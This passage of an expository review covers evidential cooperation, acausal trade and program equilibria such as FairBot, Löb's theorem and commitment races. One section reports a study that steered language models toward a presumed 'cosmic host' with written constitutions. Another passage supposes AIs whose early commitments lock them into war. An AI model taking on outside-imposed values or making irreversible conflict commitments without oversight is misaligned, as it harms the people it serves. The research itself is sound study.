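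The same kind of game works with a moral question whose only answers are "good" and "bad". In this version, members of every kind of intelligent civilization answer the question separately. Each tries to give the most common answer, knowing that the others are doing the same. Critch calls the answer that most would give the cosmic Schelling answer. A civilization can recognize it without agreeing with it or acting on it. To find it, a reasoner compares the simplest arguments for the two answers and asks which argument others are more likely to notice.

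Critch considers stealing, which he defines broadly as taking an agent's resources without permission in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what.

1. The argument for "stealing is bad" is short. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay put, whether it is one agent or a whole civilization. Groups with the norm should therefore tend to survive and grow, and so make up more of the population that answers.
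2. The argument for "stealing is good" is hard to make. Everyone would have to spend heavily on guarding what they have. The exceptions seem to need either a society without separate parts or a different meaning of "stealing".
3. Reasoners of many kinds can see this difference and can expect others to see it too.
4. Since all of them want to match the majority, they settle on "bad".

The same steps give "good" for trade that benefits both sides. Critch admits that the method is harder to apply to questions about sex and gender, which depend on the biology and history of one species. Simple arguments can also mislead the modeler. Suppose 10% of civilizations answer "good" for a simple reason, 20% answer "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% answer "good" for a reason too complicated for the modeler to follow. The modeler sees twice as much support for "bad" as for "good", although 80% of civilizations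 answer "good".

Several commenters doubted that "stealing is bad" would stand out to every kind of mind. One imagined a civilization of countless agents aligned with a central superintelligence. These agents would constantly shut one another down and reclaim resources, as programmers already do with AI coding agents, and asking permission would often waste resources. Such a civilization might approve of stealing or never think about it. Critch questioned whether this counts as stealing, since if a system takes over an agent's output at nearly every step, it makes more sense to treat the two as a single agent. He also said that he came to the example through a theory of boundaries, not because humans worry about theft. His reply preserves the norm but makes it less informative, because a modeler who knows that every civilization condemns stealing still doesn't know whom each one regards as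 having anything to steal.

Another commenter wanted to split the question, since many civilizations might agree that stealing from their own group is bad but stealing from outsiders is good. Critch answered that groups belong to larger groups, which suffer from theft between their members in the same way. A further comment pointed out that this argument doesn't obviously cover stealing from civilizations with no causal connection to one's own. Selection can favor civilizations that treat their neighbors well, but it can't favor good behavior toward civilizations they will never meet. Critch thinks the right notion of causation will eventually remove the distinction between causally connected and unconnected civilizations. Even if he is right, selection gives civilizations no obvious reason to adopt that notion.

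The answer also depends on which population the modeler imagines. One commenter thought that if resources determine the weights, Critch gives too little weight to bacteria and to single agents that have consumed their home planets. Critch suggests asking the beings in the imagined population which population they would choose, averaging their answers and repeating the process. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad", one of his simplest examples, would hold up at each step for anyone who chooses the starting population fairly.

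### The cosmic host and unaligned AIs

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) looks for norms shared within a "cosmic host", the entity or group whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. The host might consist of galactic civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation that contains humanity, or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists. He argues that it may have norms, and that humans would have moral and self-interested reasons to respect them.

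Bostrom suggests several ways the members could agree. Sufficiently enlightened beings might converge on the same preferences. Advanced societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might be drawn toward the same values. Human societies haven't converged, but he considers that weak evidence against convergence because human technology will change so much. Members might also coordinate through direct contact or by modeling one another's choices.

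Bostrom says little about what the norms would require, beyond being cooperative and modest and respecting the host's preferences. He also warns against assuming we know how the host would weight votes. It might give one vote to each person, civilization or joule of energy, or favor whoever came first. Humans shouldn't insist on the rule that seems fairest to them. So someone who knew every civilization's values could still get the norms wrong by choosing the wrong weights.

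Dai raised a second problem for Critch that also applies to Bostrom's host. Dai thinks human civilization faces a very high risk from AI and sees no reason to believe it is unusual in this. Most of the acausal economy might then consist of unaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their makers intended. We could infer much less about these AIs' values from their makers' evolution and culture.

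Bostrom considers the possibility that, although an unaligned AI could in principle have any goal, nearly all the failures that actually happen push AIs in the same direction. One theory of how alignment fails would then cover most partners, making them easier to model. If failures produce many competing goals instead, the modeler has to estimate how common each one is, and guessing the goal of one particular AI is harder still.

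A correct guess about the goal may not be enough. In one of Bostrom's examples, every existing superintelligence wants high reward. A new AI that wants high reward for itself does little for the others. To help them, it would have to want them to get high reward.

Bostrom thinks the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is, which depends partly on how easily it is satisfied. He says humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would be indifferent between the two, and Treutlein's results for linear returns suggest it would also be a poor trading partner.

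### Testing the idea on language models

The AIs that humans have built so far are the only ones available to study. A 2026 LessWrong post, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, tested whether written instructions could steer language models toward the cosmic host's preferences. The instructions took the form of a constitution, a document of principles for a model to follow. The study started with 37 clauses based on an early constitution that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Six simulated delegates with different ethical outlooks proposed amendments, and a further step combined these into one constitution for 10% credence in the host and another for 90%. (The project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, instead describes the percentage as the voting weight of the delegate who represented the host.)

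Language models also wrote 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, the model under test ranked three options: one put human welfare first, another reduced suffering, and the third followed the host's presumed norms. The study compared the answers with and without a constitution in the prompt, usually over three runs.

Without a constitution, Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare 53% of the time, reducing suffering 40% and the cosmic option 7%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 strongly favored reducing suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic option 18% of the time, which rose to 35% with the 90% constitution and fell by 15 points with the 10% one. The 90% constitution moved Opus 4.6 by only 3 points. With it, Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, but reducing suffering gained 15 points and the cosmic option only about 4. Three runs of 30 scenarios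 give 90 answers, so a change of 3 points is about three answers and one of 17 points is about fifteen.

To check whether the models were simply reacting to talk of aliens, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* also tested a constitution that left out aliens and simulations and kept only abstract reasoning about which policies agents should adopt. Under this constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic option 25 points more often. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose it 26 points more often, compared with 12 under the 90% constitution.

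The study concludes that Gemini responds to the decision theory itself. But the abstract constitution also left out a rule that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and in one scenario that rule seems to have turned several models away from the cosmic option. A constitution with the same length and structure but scrambled reasoning would be a better control. The study suggests this test but doesn't report running it.

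A separate set of questions about Newcomb-like problems gave the study's reading some support. The 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points toward evidential decision theory, compared with 12 points for Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. The Opus 4.5 result also suggests that a model can favor evidential reasoning more without giving the host much more weight. In a long debate between two copies of the older Opus 4.1, the copy instructed to be slightly more sympathetic to the host had essentially given in by turn 24. The model also objected that deferring to simulators and deferring to powerful aliens would require quite different justifications.

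These answers are evidence about how much convergence to expect among distant civilizations, though they can't show what those civilizations value. The companies probably trained their models on much of the same human writing, yet the models had different priorities. Some of the difference probably comes from how each company tunes its models. The difference can also shrink, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer to the Claude and GPT models than Gemini 3 Pro had been. Civilizations that evolved separately would start with much less in common than these models did.

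## Judging whether their decisions depend on one's own

A civilization that knows a partner's values knows what to offer, but it must also judge whether offering it makes the partner more likely to give something in return. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and Alice is 90% sure that Bob will pay. If she would be just as sure after keeping her own dollar, an evidential reasoner in her place would keep it. The decision depends on how much more likely Bob is to pay if she pays than if she doesn't. Finnveden (2023), in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, calls this difference her acausal influence on Bob. If it is 50 percentage points, paying gains her 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, but if it is below about 33 points, she loses money on average by paying.

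Alice can't check the number directly, because she only sees what happens after one of the two choices she is comparing. Another well-informed agent could disagree with her about the number, and no experiment would settle the disagreement.

### Cooperation as an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player does the best it can while treating the others' actions as fixed, so players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma defect. In 2007, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed an alternative, the dependency equilibrium. This is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which every action with positive probability gives the player who takes it the highest available expected utility, conditional on taking it. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* extends the concept to players who are unsure of one another's types.

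In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. If both players believe that they will both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, each expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Defecting is worse, so it must have zero probability in equilibrium. But if ε is zero, the expected payoff from defecting is undefined, because it is conditional on an event of probability zero. Spohn's definition therefore uses the limit as ε shrinks toward zero. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff throughout, so certain mutual cooperation counts as a dependency equilibrium.

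Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. Players who believe that their actions are independent will defect, and Treutlein proves that a dependency equilibrium with independent actions is always a Nash equilibrium. The concept therefore shows that two agents could consistently expect each other to cooperate, but it doesn't give them a reason to expect cooperation.

### When the two sides face different choices

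Two copies of one program have the same options, so it is clear which of their acts correspond. This is much less clear for a civilization that could relieve suffering and one that could preserve art. In *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), Finnveden suggests that such agents compare their decision procedures instead of their particular acts. An agent looks for joint policies under which every participant expects to do better than by pursuing only its own values, then picks one that is fair and efficient and would stand out to the others. The argument for this procedure doesn't depend on the agent's own situation, so a very different agent could find it just as persuasive. One agent's decision to follow the procedure would then be evidence that the other follows it too.

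In one of his examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any sum to Alice. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If Bob's part is to transfer *x*, Alice expects to gain 0.5*x* − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − *x*. Both expect to gain from any transfer between $2 and $2.50, and at about $2.33 their expected gains are equal, at about $0.17 each.

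Finnveden also derives a test for whether two parties have any worthwhile deal, provided at least one of them can adjust how much it gives. A party's leverage is the amount the other party gains for each unit the first gives up. A worthwhile deal exists if the product of the two influences and the two leverages is more than 1. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

In a large world, Alice's choice is also evidence about the choices of the many agents who share her values and would make the same sacrifice. The test therefore divides each side's influence on the other type by its influence on its own. Suppose Alice values only paperclips and can make them for $6 each, or staples for $1 each. Bob values only staples, and in his world both cost $6 each. Alice can make six staples for the price of one paperclip, so her leverage is 6, while Bob's is 1. If they are the only two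 agents and each has an influence of 0.1 on the other, they can't trade, because the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than 1. If there are huge numbers of both types and the influence within each type is 0.2, the product becomes (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 = 1.5, and trade is possible.

A weak correlation with distant partners therefore needn't rule out a trade, as long as an agent's correlation with its own kind is also weak. Suppose the suffering reducer and the art lover could each provide the other with 100 units of value by giving up 1. Their trade would be worthwhile as long as each side's influence on the other type was more than 1% of its influence on its own type.

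It is unclear how much the correlation depends on shared values. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Finnveden gives an argument that they matter little. The case for cooperating is much the same whatever one's values, so a decision to act on it should be similar evidence about everyone who considers it. But most of what we know about how people respond to such arguments comes from observing others. One's own decision may therefore add information mainly about especially similar agents, and shared values may be part of that similarity. Finnveden is very uncertain, but estimates that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. If the figure were exactly 10% for each of two groups, they could trade if each could give the other more than 10 units of value for every unit it gave up.

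DiGiovanni (2025) is more pessimistic in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He thinks agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with the decisions of those who share their values, so he doubts that ECL should guide what humans and early AIs do. He thinks the same is probably true for advanced superintelligences.

Finnveden thinks human choices are less likely to be analogous to those of AIs than to those of humans with other values. This matters a great deal if, as Dai suggests, unaligned AIs make up most of the acausal economy. But correlation also depends on how agents decide. Someone who follows EDT, and believes that many AIs but few civilizations without advanced AI follow it too, might have more influence on the average AI than on the average member of such a civilization. However, the AIs would have the same doubts about influencing those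 civilizations. Finnveden therefore expects the AIs' ratio, their influence on those civilizations relative to their influence on other AIs, to fall in proportion, so that the product of the two sides' ratios stays below 1.

### Agents that see only how similar they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents who can measure their similarity instead of guessing it. Two players each submit a policy to play a game for them. Before acting, each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are, possibly with noise.

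In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each player chooses a threshold as its policy, then receives a number and cooperates if the number is no higher than the threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. If one then lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2 on average. But the gap of 0.1 also makes its partner defect 10% of the time, so the first player loses 0.3 on average, which leaves it worse off overall. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since two players with thresholds of zero or less have no reason to raise them.

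The paper's first main theorem shows that an outcome can be an equilibrium under some measure of difference exactly when it gives each player at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff an opponent could hold it to. These are the same outcomes that players could reach if they could read each other's entire source code. The proof uses a measure tailored to the outcome. A policy receives a 0 if it meets the intended partner and a 1 if it meets anything else, and it punishes if it receives a 1. Such a contrived measure can even support a lopsided outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time.

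A second theorem covers symmetric games where each player's action adds separately to the payoffs. It shows that both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium unless another equilibrium is better for both. The theorem assumes that the measure treats both players alike, that nothing looks more similar to a policy than its copy, and that high readings reveal little. The payoffs must be equal because a player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

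Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks on a harder version of the dilemma, in which cooperating means approximating a complicated function. Full mutual cooperation gives each network a payoff of −1, and full mutual defection gives each −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first practiced against copies of itself and against random opponents, which made the networks cooperate almost fully. They quickly became less cooperative once they started responding to each other, but in 26 of the 28 runs they reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

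A policy of cooperating only with similar opponents helps a network only if its opponents follow the same policy, so networks that start from random behavior are unlikely to discover it. Distant civilizations could have the same problem. Two of them might reason very similarly and still defect, unless something in their history led them to treat similarity as a reason to cooperate.

Distant civilizations also lack the information that these policies receive, a measure of how different the players are. A mediator could supply a credible measure, or agents could see that they came from the same code base, but civilizations out of contact would have to estimate their similarity from their models of each other. In this setup, a player who changes its policy also changes the number its opponent receives. Even a causal decision theorist could therefore accept the results, but they don't show that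 one should cooperate without such a signal.

### Different shortcuts to the same theory

No real agent can carry out FDT or UDT exactly, and two agents that try will probably approximate it differently. Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that this prevents cooperation between all but near-copies if the theories rely on something like causal reasoning about logic. Such an agent imagines that its own algorithm returns "cooperate" and asks what else would be different. If its partner runs a different approximation, the partner's output stays the same in the imagined case, so defecting looks better. The partner reasons the same way, so both defect.

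Kollin's remedy is to use logical conditional probabilities, so that the agent asks how likely its partner's algorithm is to return "cooperate", given that its own does. Two approximations of the same ideal can be evidence about each other even if neither determines the other's output, so the agents can still have reason to cooperate. But this makes FDT much more like EDT. Its followers would again have to work out which correlations to act on, a problem that FDT seemed to avoid in the smoking case.

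Finnveden's work suggests another reply. Two agents who calculate differently might both decide to look for a fair joint policy, and their choices could correlate at that earlier step. But he isn't sure that a crude attempt at his procedure is evidence about agents who use a far more advanced version, especially if they would change the procedure a lot on reflection. This doubt would apply to a young civilization that hopes to trade with superintelligences.

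Even exact copies can fail to coordinate if they are in different situations. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma between twins in the roles of guard and inmate. An FDT agent considers only what agents with its own beliefs and observations would do, so the guard doesn't treat its decision as determining the inmate's. The twins could have avoided the problem by choosing a single policy for both roles in advance.

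### What a modeler can safely learn

A modeler that works out its partner's choice before making its own loses its influence over that choice, like the players in Oesterheld's example who heard from the postal worker. It will then defect unless it is updateless.

The online FAQ on ECL points out an apparent conflict. Learning about a partner seems to help in acausal trade but to do harm in ECL. The FAQ suggests that the two cases involve learning different kinds of things, and Finnveden's analysis supports this. He assumes that agents neither predict nor observe one another's choices. Let *e* be a fact that is equally likely whichever way Alice chooses. Her present influence on Bob is then the average of what it would be after learning whether *e* is true:

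influence = P(*e*) × (influence if *e*) + P(not *e*) × (influence if not *e*).

Learning *e* may raise or lower her influence, but she can't expect it to do either on average. This is true when *e* is whether Bob uses an algorithm like hers, but not when *e* is what Bob chooses. Her own choice affects how likely his is, and learning what he chose leaves her with no influence, whatever it was.

Evidence of the safe kind can make an unprofitable deal profitable. Suppose Alice and Bob can again each pay $1 to send the other $3. Their influence on each other is 0.5 if their algorithms are similar and 0.1 if not, and both possibilities are equally likely. If they pay without checking, their average influence is 0.3, so each expects 0.3 × $3 − $1, a loss of $0.10. If both check and pay only when the algorithms are similar, each has a 50% chance of an expected gain of 0.5 × $3 − $1, or $0.50. That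 is worth $0.25 on average, minus the cost of checking.

Influence may also run in only one direction. Finnveden imagines three agents, each of whom can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, as Bob does on Carol and Carol on Alice, with no influence in the other direction. If Alice pays Bob, this is evidence that Bob pays Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If Alice pays Carol, this is evidence that Bob pays Alice, who therefore expects a net gain of $0.50. Each agent should therefore help the one who can influence it.

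The agents can then pay $0.10 to find out whether a particular influence is total or absent, with each equally likely. If Alice pays only after confirming her influence on Bob, her expected gain falls to $0.15, because Bob follows the analogous policy and pays half as often. If she pays only after confirming Carol's influence on her, her expected gain rises to $0.90. An agent should therefore investigate who can influence it, and whom it can influence matters only insofar as the two are related. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and is still puzzled by it. If he is right, a modeler must study what its partners believe about their correlation with it.

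Learning too much about one's own position can also spoil a deal. Two civilizations that are equally likely to become powerful could both gain from a policy that whichever one becomes powerful will help the other. Once they learn which one it is, the powerful one has nothing to gain from helping.

### Committing too early

An updateless agent can learn all of this and still cooperate, because it follows the policy that looked best before it had the information. The difficulty is becoming updateless at the right time.

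Finnveden shows that an EDT agent would not choose to become updateless in the most obvious sense. Suppose Alice and Bob each build a successor that can pay $1 to send the other's successor $10. Each can build either an agent that always defects or an updateless agent whose choice almost certainly matches that of any other updateless agent. Alice thinks Bob has a 50% chance of building the updateless kind, whatever she does. Her own updateless agent would pay, because it would expect to gain 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice's choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob's successor will do, so she saves $1 by building the defector. An EDT agent therefore wants its successor to help those the agent is correlated with now, and has no reason to want the successor to act on correlations that only the successor has. Becoming updateless also won't restore a correlation the agent has already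 lost by learning too much.

But agents who commit early do so with less understanding, and competition could push them to commit much too soon. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how a situation arose. Such agents give in to credible commitments and exploit others who would give in, so each wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash. Among agents who model each other, one commits first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and partners who can model an agent's reasoning will detect any bluff. Each agent gains by committing sooner, even though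 all of them would do better if they all thought for longer.

In an example from Kokotajlo, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into war. In Treutlein's example, if the two allies and the third player each insisted on the solution that favors their side, their demands would add up to seven sixths of the surplus. Civilizations that can never meet couldn't fight a war, but they could lose the trade, or carry out threats by doing things at home that the other side hates.

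One reply is that sensible agents would refuse to reward whoever commits first, which would make racing pointless. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't cover such agents, since they care about how a demand came about. But they still have to tell fair demands from unfair ones, and the two AIs in his example go to war because they disagree about which demands are fair. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, though he thinks they might matter more than giving AIs the right values.

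The FAQ says that commitment races don't seem to make sense in ECL alone. A race requires agents to respond to commitments they have learned about, and ECL doesn't require such responses. An agent that rushes to commit also has evidence that similar agents are rushing, so Finnveden thinks ECL might discourage rushing. Commitment races are a greater danger in acausal trade proper.

Finnveden also observes that every decision theory formalized so far can leave an agent worse off for having learned something. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* still listed incompatible commitments as a way powerful AIs could end up in conflict. AIs in contact with each other might at least be able to audit one another's commitments. A distant civilization would have to predict its partners' commitments while deciding how much more to learn before making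 its own, and no existing theory specifies when it should stop learning and commit.

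## Modeling agents who are modeling you

It is hard to predict a partner whose choice depends on what it expects the predictor to do. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied this problem using program games. In a program game, each player submits a computer program to play an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, on its behalf. Each program can read the other's source code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could gain by switching programs while the others kept theirs. In the prisoner's dilemmas below, a player again gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

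An obvious program to submit would run the other player's program and copy its move. If both players submit it, the following happens.

1. To choose A's move, A's program runs B's program, with A's program as the opponent.
2. To choose its own move, this copy of B's program runs A's program, with B's as the opponent.
3. The new copy of A's program runs B's again, and so on.

Each copy waits for an answer from the next, so neither program ever halts.

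The loop arises only if both sides do this. In Filan's podcast episode *49* (2026), Oesterheld notes that copying works well if one player submits its program first. The other player then knows that the program will copy its move, so its best move is to cooperate. A civilization too weak to simulate anyone might still trade with a stronger one, if it had good reason to think the stronger one would reciprocate. But if both sides want to make their help conditional, they need a way to end the loop.

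The oldest solution dates from the 1980s and involves no prediction. The program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies get 2 each, and a player who submitted anything else would get at most 1. But the match has to be exact, which civilizations that have never met could hardly manage. Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break the match, as would writing "if different, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if equal, cooperate, else defect".

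Comparing code, like using a tailored measure of similarity, can support lopsided outcomes. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about results like this because they allow many bad outcomes as well as good ones.

### Stopping the loop at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a small change to the copying program. The new program, usually called ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

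If both players submit this program with ε = 0.1, A's program has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs B's program, which also has a 10% chance of stopping there, and so on. The probability that the chain continues past *n* runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of runs, counting the first, is 1/ε, or 10 here, and the chance of more than 44 is below 1%. The copy that ends the chain cooperates, and every copy above it makes the same move, so both players always cooperate.

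A player who submits a program that always defects gets 3 if its opponent happens to cooperate at random, and 1 otherwise. On average this comes to

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Cooperating would have given it 2, so defecting gains it nothing as long as ε is at most 1/2. At ε = 0.1, the defector gets only 1.2. Defecting some of the time doesn't help either, because a program that cooperates with probability *p* gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*, which increases with *p* whenever ε is below 1/2. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which raise the limit to 2/3.

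Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds take place only in simulation. The program responds to what its opponent does, so extra spaces in the opponent's code make no difference. It also doesn't need to analyze how its opponent works, so it could deal with a large neural network that nobody can interpret.

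A very small ε makes the chain long for little benefit. At ε = 0.001, the programs make 1,000 runs on average before reaching the same answer. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could recognize two such programs and, without running the chain, work out that both cooperate.

The program also cooperates with opponents that would have cooperated anyway, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. A civilization that behaved like this would give partners something in return for help they were already giving. Oesterheld isn't sure that this is always a mistake. A strategic opponent might have chosen at random between a program that always cooperates and programs that check how others treat unconditional cooperators. In that case, exploiting the unconditional cooperator could lead to a lower payoff. He finds this much less plausible when the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

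### Three or more players

A civilization in a large world has many potential partners, but the simple program doesn't extend to several at once. Suppose each program stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of its opponents. Each run then starts 1.8 more runs on average, so the number of simulations usually grows without end, and the chance that the process ever halts is only one in nine.

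*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating one opponent at random doesn't solve the problem in general. In its example, players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to everyone, themselves included, or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. Player 2 would get 11 by defecting alone, but only 5 if player 3 then defected too and player 1 took 3 from player 2. This threat would deter player 2, as long as player 1 knows whom to punish. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

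Their solution is to control the randomness inside the simulations. Suppose all players receive the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it makes an opening move. If there are three, it simulates every player, including itself, with the first one, two or three numbers removed from the list. This gives it a history of three imaginary rounds, and it chooses its move in response. Every nested program has a lower count than the program that runs it, so all the programs halt.

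Implemented naively, this method takes 4⁹ = 262,144 runs for three players and nine imaginary rounds, the average number of rounds at ε = 0.1. Storing and reusing each result would reduce this to 28 runs, which would matter a great deal if each run contained minds.

With a shared list, programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its minimax payoff. Distant civilizations have no such list. They might try using the digits of a mathematical constant, but the method requires that programs be unable to detect when they are being simulated. A program given the constant could detect this by checking whether the first few digits were missing.

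If each player uses its own random numbers instead, the simulations still halt, but the players simulate different histories. In the interview, Oesterheld describes two players trying to keep a third, Alice, from defecting. If Alice defects only occasionally, one player's simulation may show her defecting while the other's shows everyone cooperating. The first player then punishes her alone, which may not work if it takes both players to punish her.

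Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs can reach the full range of outcomes that comparing code allows. But they recover a similar result when each player's action adds separately to everyone's payoffs. In that case, the average harm from several punishments doesn't depend on whether they happen together. In their three-player example, which has additive payoffs, private randomness is enough to make everyone cooperate. Treutlein's model of ECL also assumes additive payoffs, so the lack of shared randomness may hinder cooperation between distant civilizations less than it would in general.

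### Watching the same simulation

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study two AI agents who together watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma before they play it. If the simulated agents have no simulation of their own to watch, the agents who see one know they are real. Neither then expects its move to affect the other's, so both defect.

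Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not starting another simulation, so the process eventually ends. Every agent must now consider that it may be in a simulation that someone else is watching. Suppose each agent cooperates until it sees the other defect at a deeper level, and defects from then on. An agent deciding whether to be the first to defect has a 1% chance of being real, in which case defecting raises its payoff by 1. It has a 99% chance of being simulated, in which case the real agents see the defection and end up with 1 each instead of 2. Defecting therefore lowers the expected payoff by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

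This nested-simulation setup is provably equivalent to a repeated game that continues after each round with 99% probability. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. The equivalence requires that agents can't tell a simulation from reality and care only about real outcomes. The setup also allows extortion. For instance, one agent could insist on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

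Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to use such a device only if everyone gains, because all the players would have to agree to it. Distant civilizations can't make that agreement or observe the same simulation. At most, each could run its own simulation of the interaction, which brings back the problem of mismatched histories.

### Replacing simulation with proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do without running it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihaly Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what the other can prove. They don't get stuck like the copying programs because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own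 provability.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can describe programs and proofs. Löb's theorem says that if Peano arithmetic proves "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true", it also proves *x*. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true.

Let *x* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate with each other.

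1. Suppose *x* is provable. Then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.
2. Therefore, if *x* is provable, *x* is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic also proves *x*.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The programs don't need identical code, since each step of the argument depends only on what they do when they find a proof. But by the same argument, two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, would both defect. Oesterheld therefore stresses that a program must look for a proof of the good outcome. Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy.

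FairBot as described isn't quite a program, because its search through every possible proof never ends if there is no proof to find. Critch (2016, published 2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check proofs only up to some length. The two programs can have different length limits, as long as both are high enough.

FairBot is one of a family called modal agents, whose moves depend on whether they can prove certain statements. PrudentBot, another modal agent, defects against unconditional cooperators. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that a constant defector cooperates, so without this assumption PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot would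 ever defect.

Barasz and colleagues discuss several obstacles to defining a best modal agent. Distant civilizations might therefore choose different programs, so it matters whether those programs would cooperate with one another. Oesterheld shows that four of the main ones do: the ε-grounded program, FairBot, PrudentBot and a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The last program can easily prove this about the ε-grounded program, which either cooperates at random or copies its opponent. PrudentBot must be adjusted to accept that the ε-grounded program defects against a constant defector with probability 1 − ε instead of with certainty. The older program that cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own doesn't cooperate with any of the four.

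### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma, a newer result, gives a simpler way to get cooperation by proof. Let □*x* mean "*x* is provable", and let *x* now stand for "every member of the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls a group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that if the group provably cooperates, it does cooperate. Suppose each member follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the group is trustworthy". If such a proof exists, all members cooperate, so the rule guarantees □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. By Payor's lemma, any system that proves a statement of this form also proves *x*.

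The derivation takes six lines.

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If *x* is true, it is true whether or not it is provable.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. This follows from line 1 because anything the system proves is provable, and because if an implication and its first part are both provable, so is its second part.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the assumption, which the members' rule guarantees.
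4. □*x* → *x*. Lines 2 and 3 together imply that the group is trustworthy.
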